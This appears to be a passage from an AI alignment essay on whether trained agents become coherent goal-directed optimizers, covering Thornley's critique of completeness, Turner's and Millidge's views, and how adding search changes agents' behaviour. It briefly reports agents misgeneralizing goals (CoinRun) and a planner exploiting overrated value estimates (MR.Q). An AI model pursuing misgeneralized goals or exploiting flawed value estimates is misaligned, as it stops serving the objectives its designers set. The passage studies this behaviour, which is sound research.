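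The disputed axiom is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and still can't when the Paris job pays $100 more. If the agent were indifferent between the original jobs, the extra $100 would make it prefer Paris. Because it can't rank them, the agent could leave the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then leave Rome for the same Paris job without the extra $100. Each step seems permissible, but the agent ends up with the same job and $100 less.

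The policy can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid Paris job, it refuses the worse-paid Paris job. It still has no utility function that ranks Paris against Rome.

A critic in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that the theorems are real and relevant, and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. The rule also requires memory, because a policy that sees only the current offer can't know what it turned down earlier. Pressure to avoid losses could still push such a policy toward a complete ranking. An agent with memory could avoid losses either by following the rule or by completing its ranking, and theory doesn't settle which one training would produce.

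### Policies that repeat what worked

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward reinforces whatever computation led to it, and that a trained agent need not pursue reward. The agent may acquire many tendencies that apply in different situations. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* extends this idea to other optimization processes and argues against assuming that trained systems have fixed final goals. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, which fits Turner's account but would also fit a simple goal of reaching the end.

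Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the classification of iterative and amortized methods, thinks the distinction matters for safety. With enough computation, a planner can act very differently from how it has acted before, while an amortized agent can only generalize from its training data. Millidge therefore expects an amortized agent to stay closer to its past behavior and improve gradually, with sudden jumps from little data less likely. Designers can influence it through the choice of data as well as the reward. In this view, asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 doesn't produce future knowledge, because the model imitates the kind of text that exists today.

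Millidge is right that a fixed network can't keep improving its answer by running longer. But staying close to past behavior isn't always safe, because the same behavior can have very different consequences in an unfamiliar situation. The sphere-visiting agent competently followed a partner that led it to the wrong spheres, and KataGo built its usual large groups while an opponent surrounded them.

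Training data also limits a policy less when search produces the data. AlphaZero's network began with random moves, learned from its own searches and came to play far better than its early examples. Millidge expects future systems to combine amortization with planning. Millidge also allows that a network might learn to search internally, though a fixed number of layers makes powerful internal search difficult. The Sokoban agent builds and revises plans by running its layers repeatedly.

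### What should happen when a system adds search

If losses push systems toward coherence, adding search should speed this up, because search compares options by their consequences and rejects some that the policy would have chosen. The chess evidence partly supports this. Leela's outputs were inconsistent far less often with 400 search nodes than with one, and search recovered most of the winning moves that the network's final layers had overridden.

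If Shah's argument is right, the effect will depend on what the search evaluates. A planner that scores outcomes is goal-directed because someone built it that way, so no coherence theorem is needed to explain why it pursues goals. Thornley's argument also applies, because an ordinary search gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be ranked. The search therefore supplies the completeness that the theorems only assume. A designer could instead use several scores, refuse to trade one off against another, and add the rule about options already turned down.

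Greater coherence also doesn't guarantee better results. Adding a planner to the MR.Q agent made it do more to maximize its value estimates, but it got much less reward on a task where it had to make a humanoid stand. This happened because the planner favored actions that the value function overrated.

Turner holds that a policy that controls its own search will use it to serve whatever tendencies it learned in training. Millidge's view implies that more search will let a system move further from its past behavior. GPT-6 Astra could write planners for games it had never seen, which supports the concern that a mostly amortized system can create its own explicit optimizer.

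These predictions can all be true of the same system. An experiment could test them by keeping an agent's network fixed, varying its search budget, and measuring both how consistent its choices are and how far they depart from its behavior in training. The tests on Leela measured only consistency, in a game where the rules fix the goal. For an agent that writes its own planner, the experiment would also need to record which goal the agent gives the planner.
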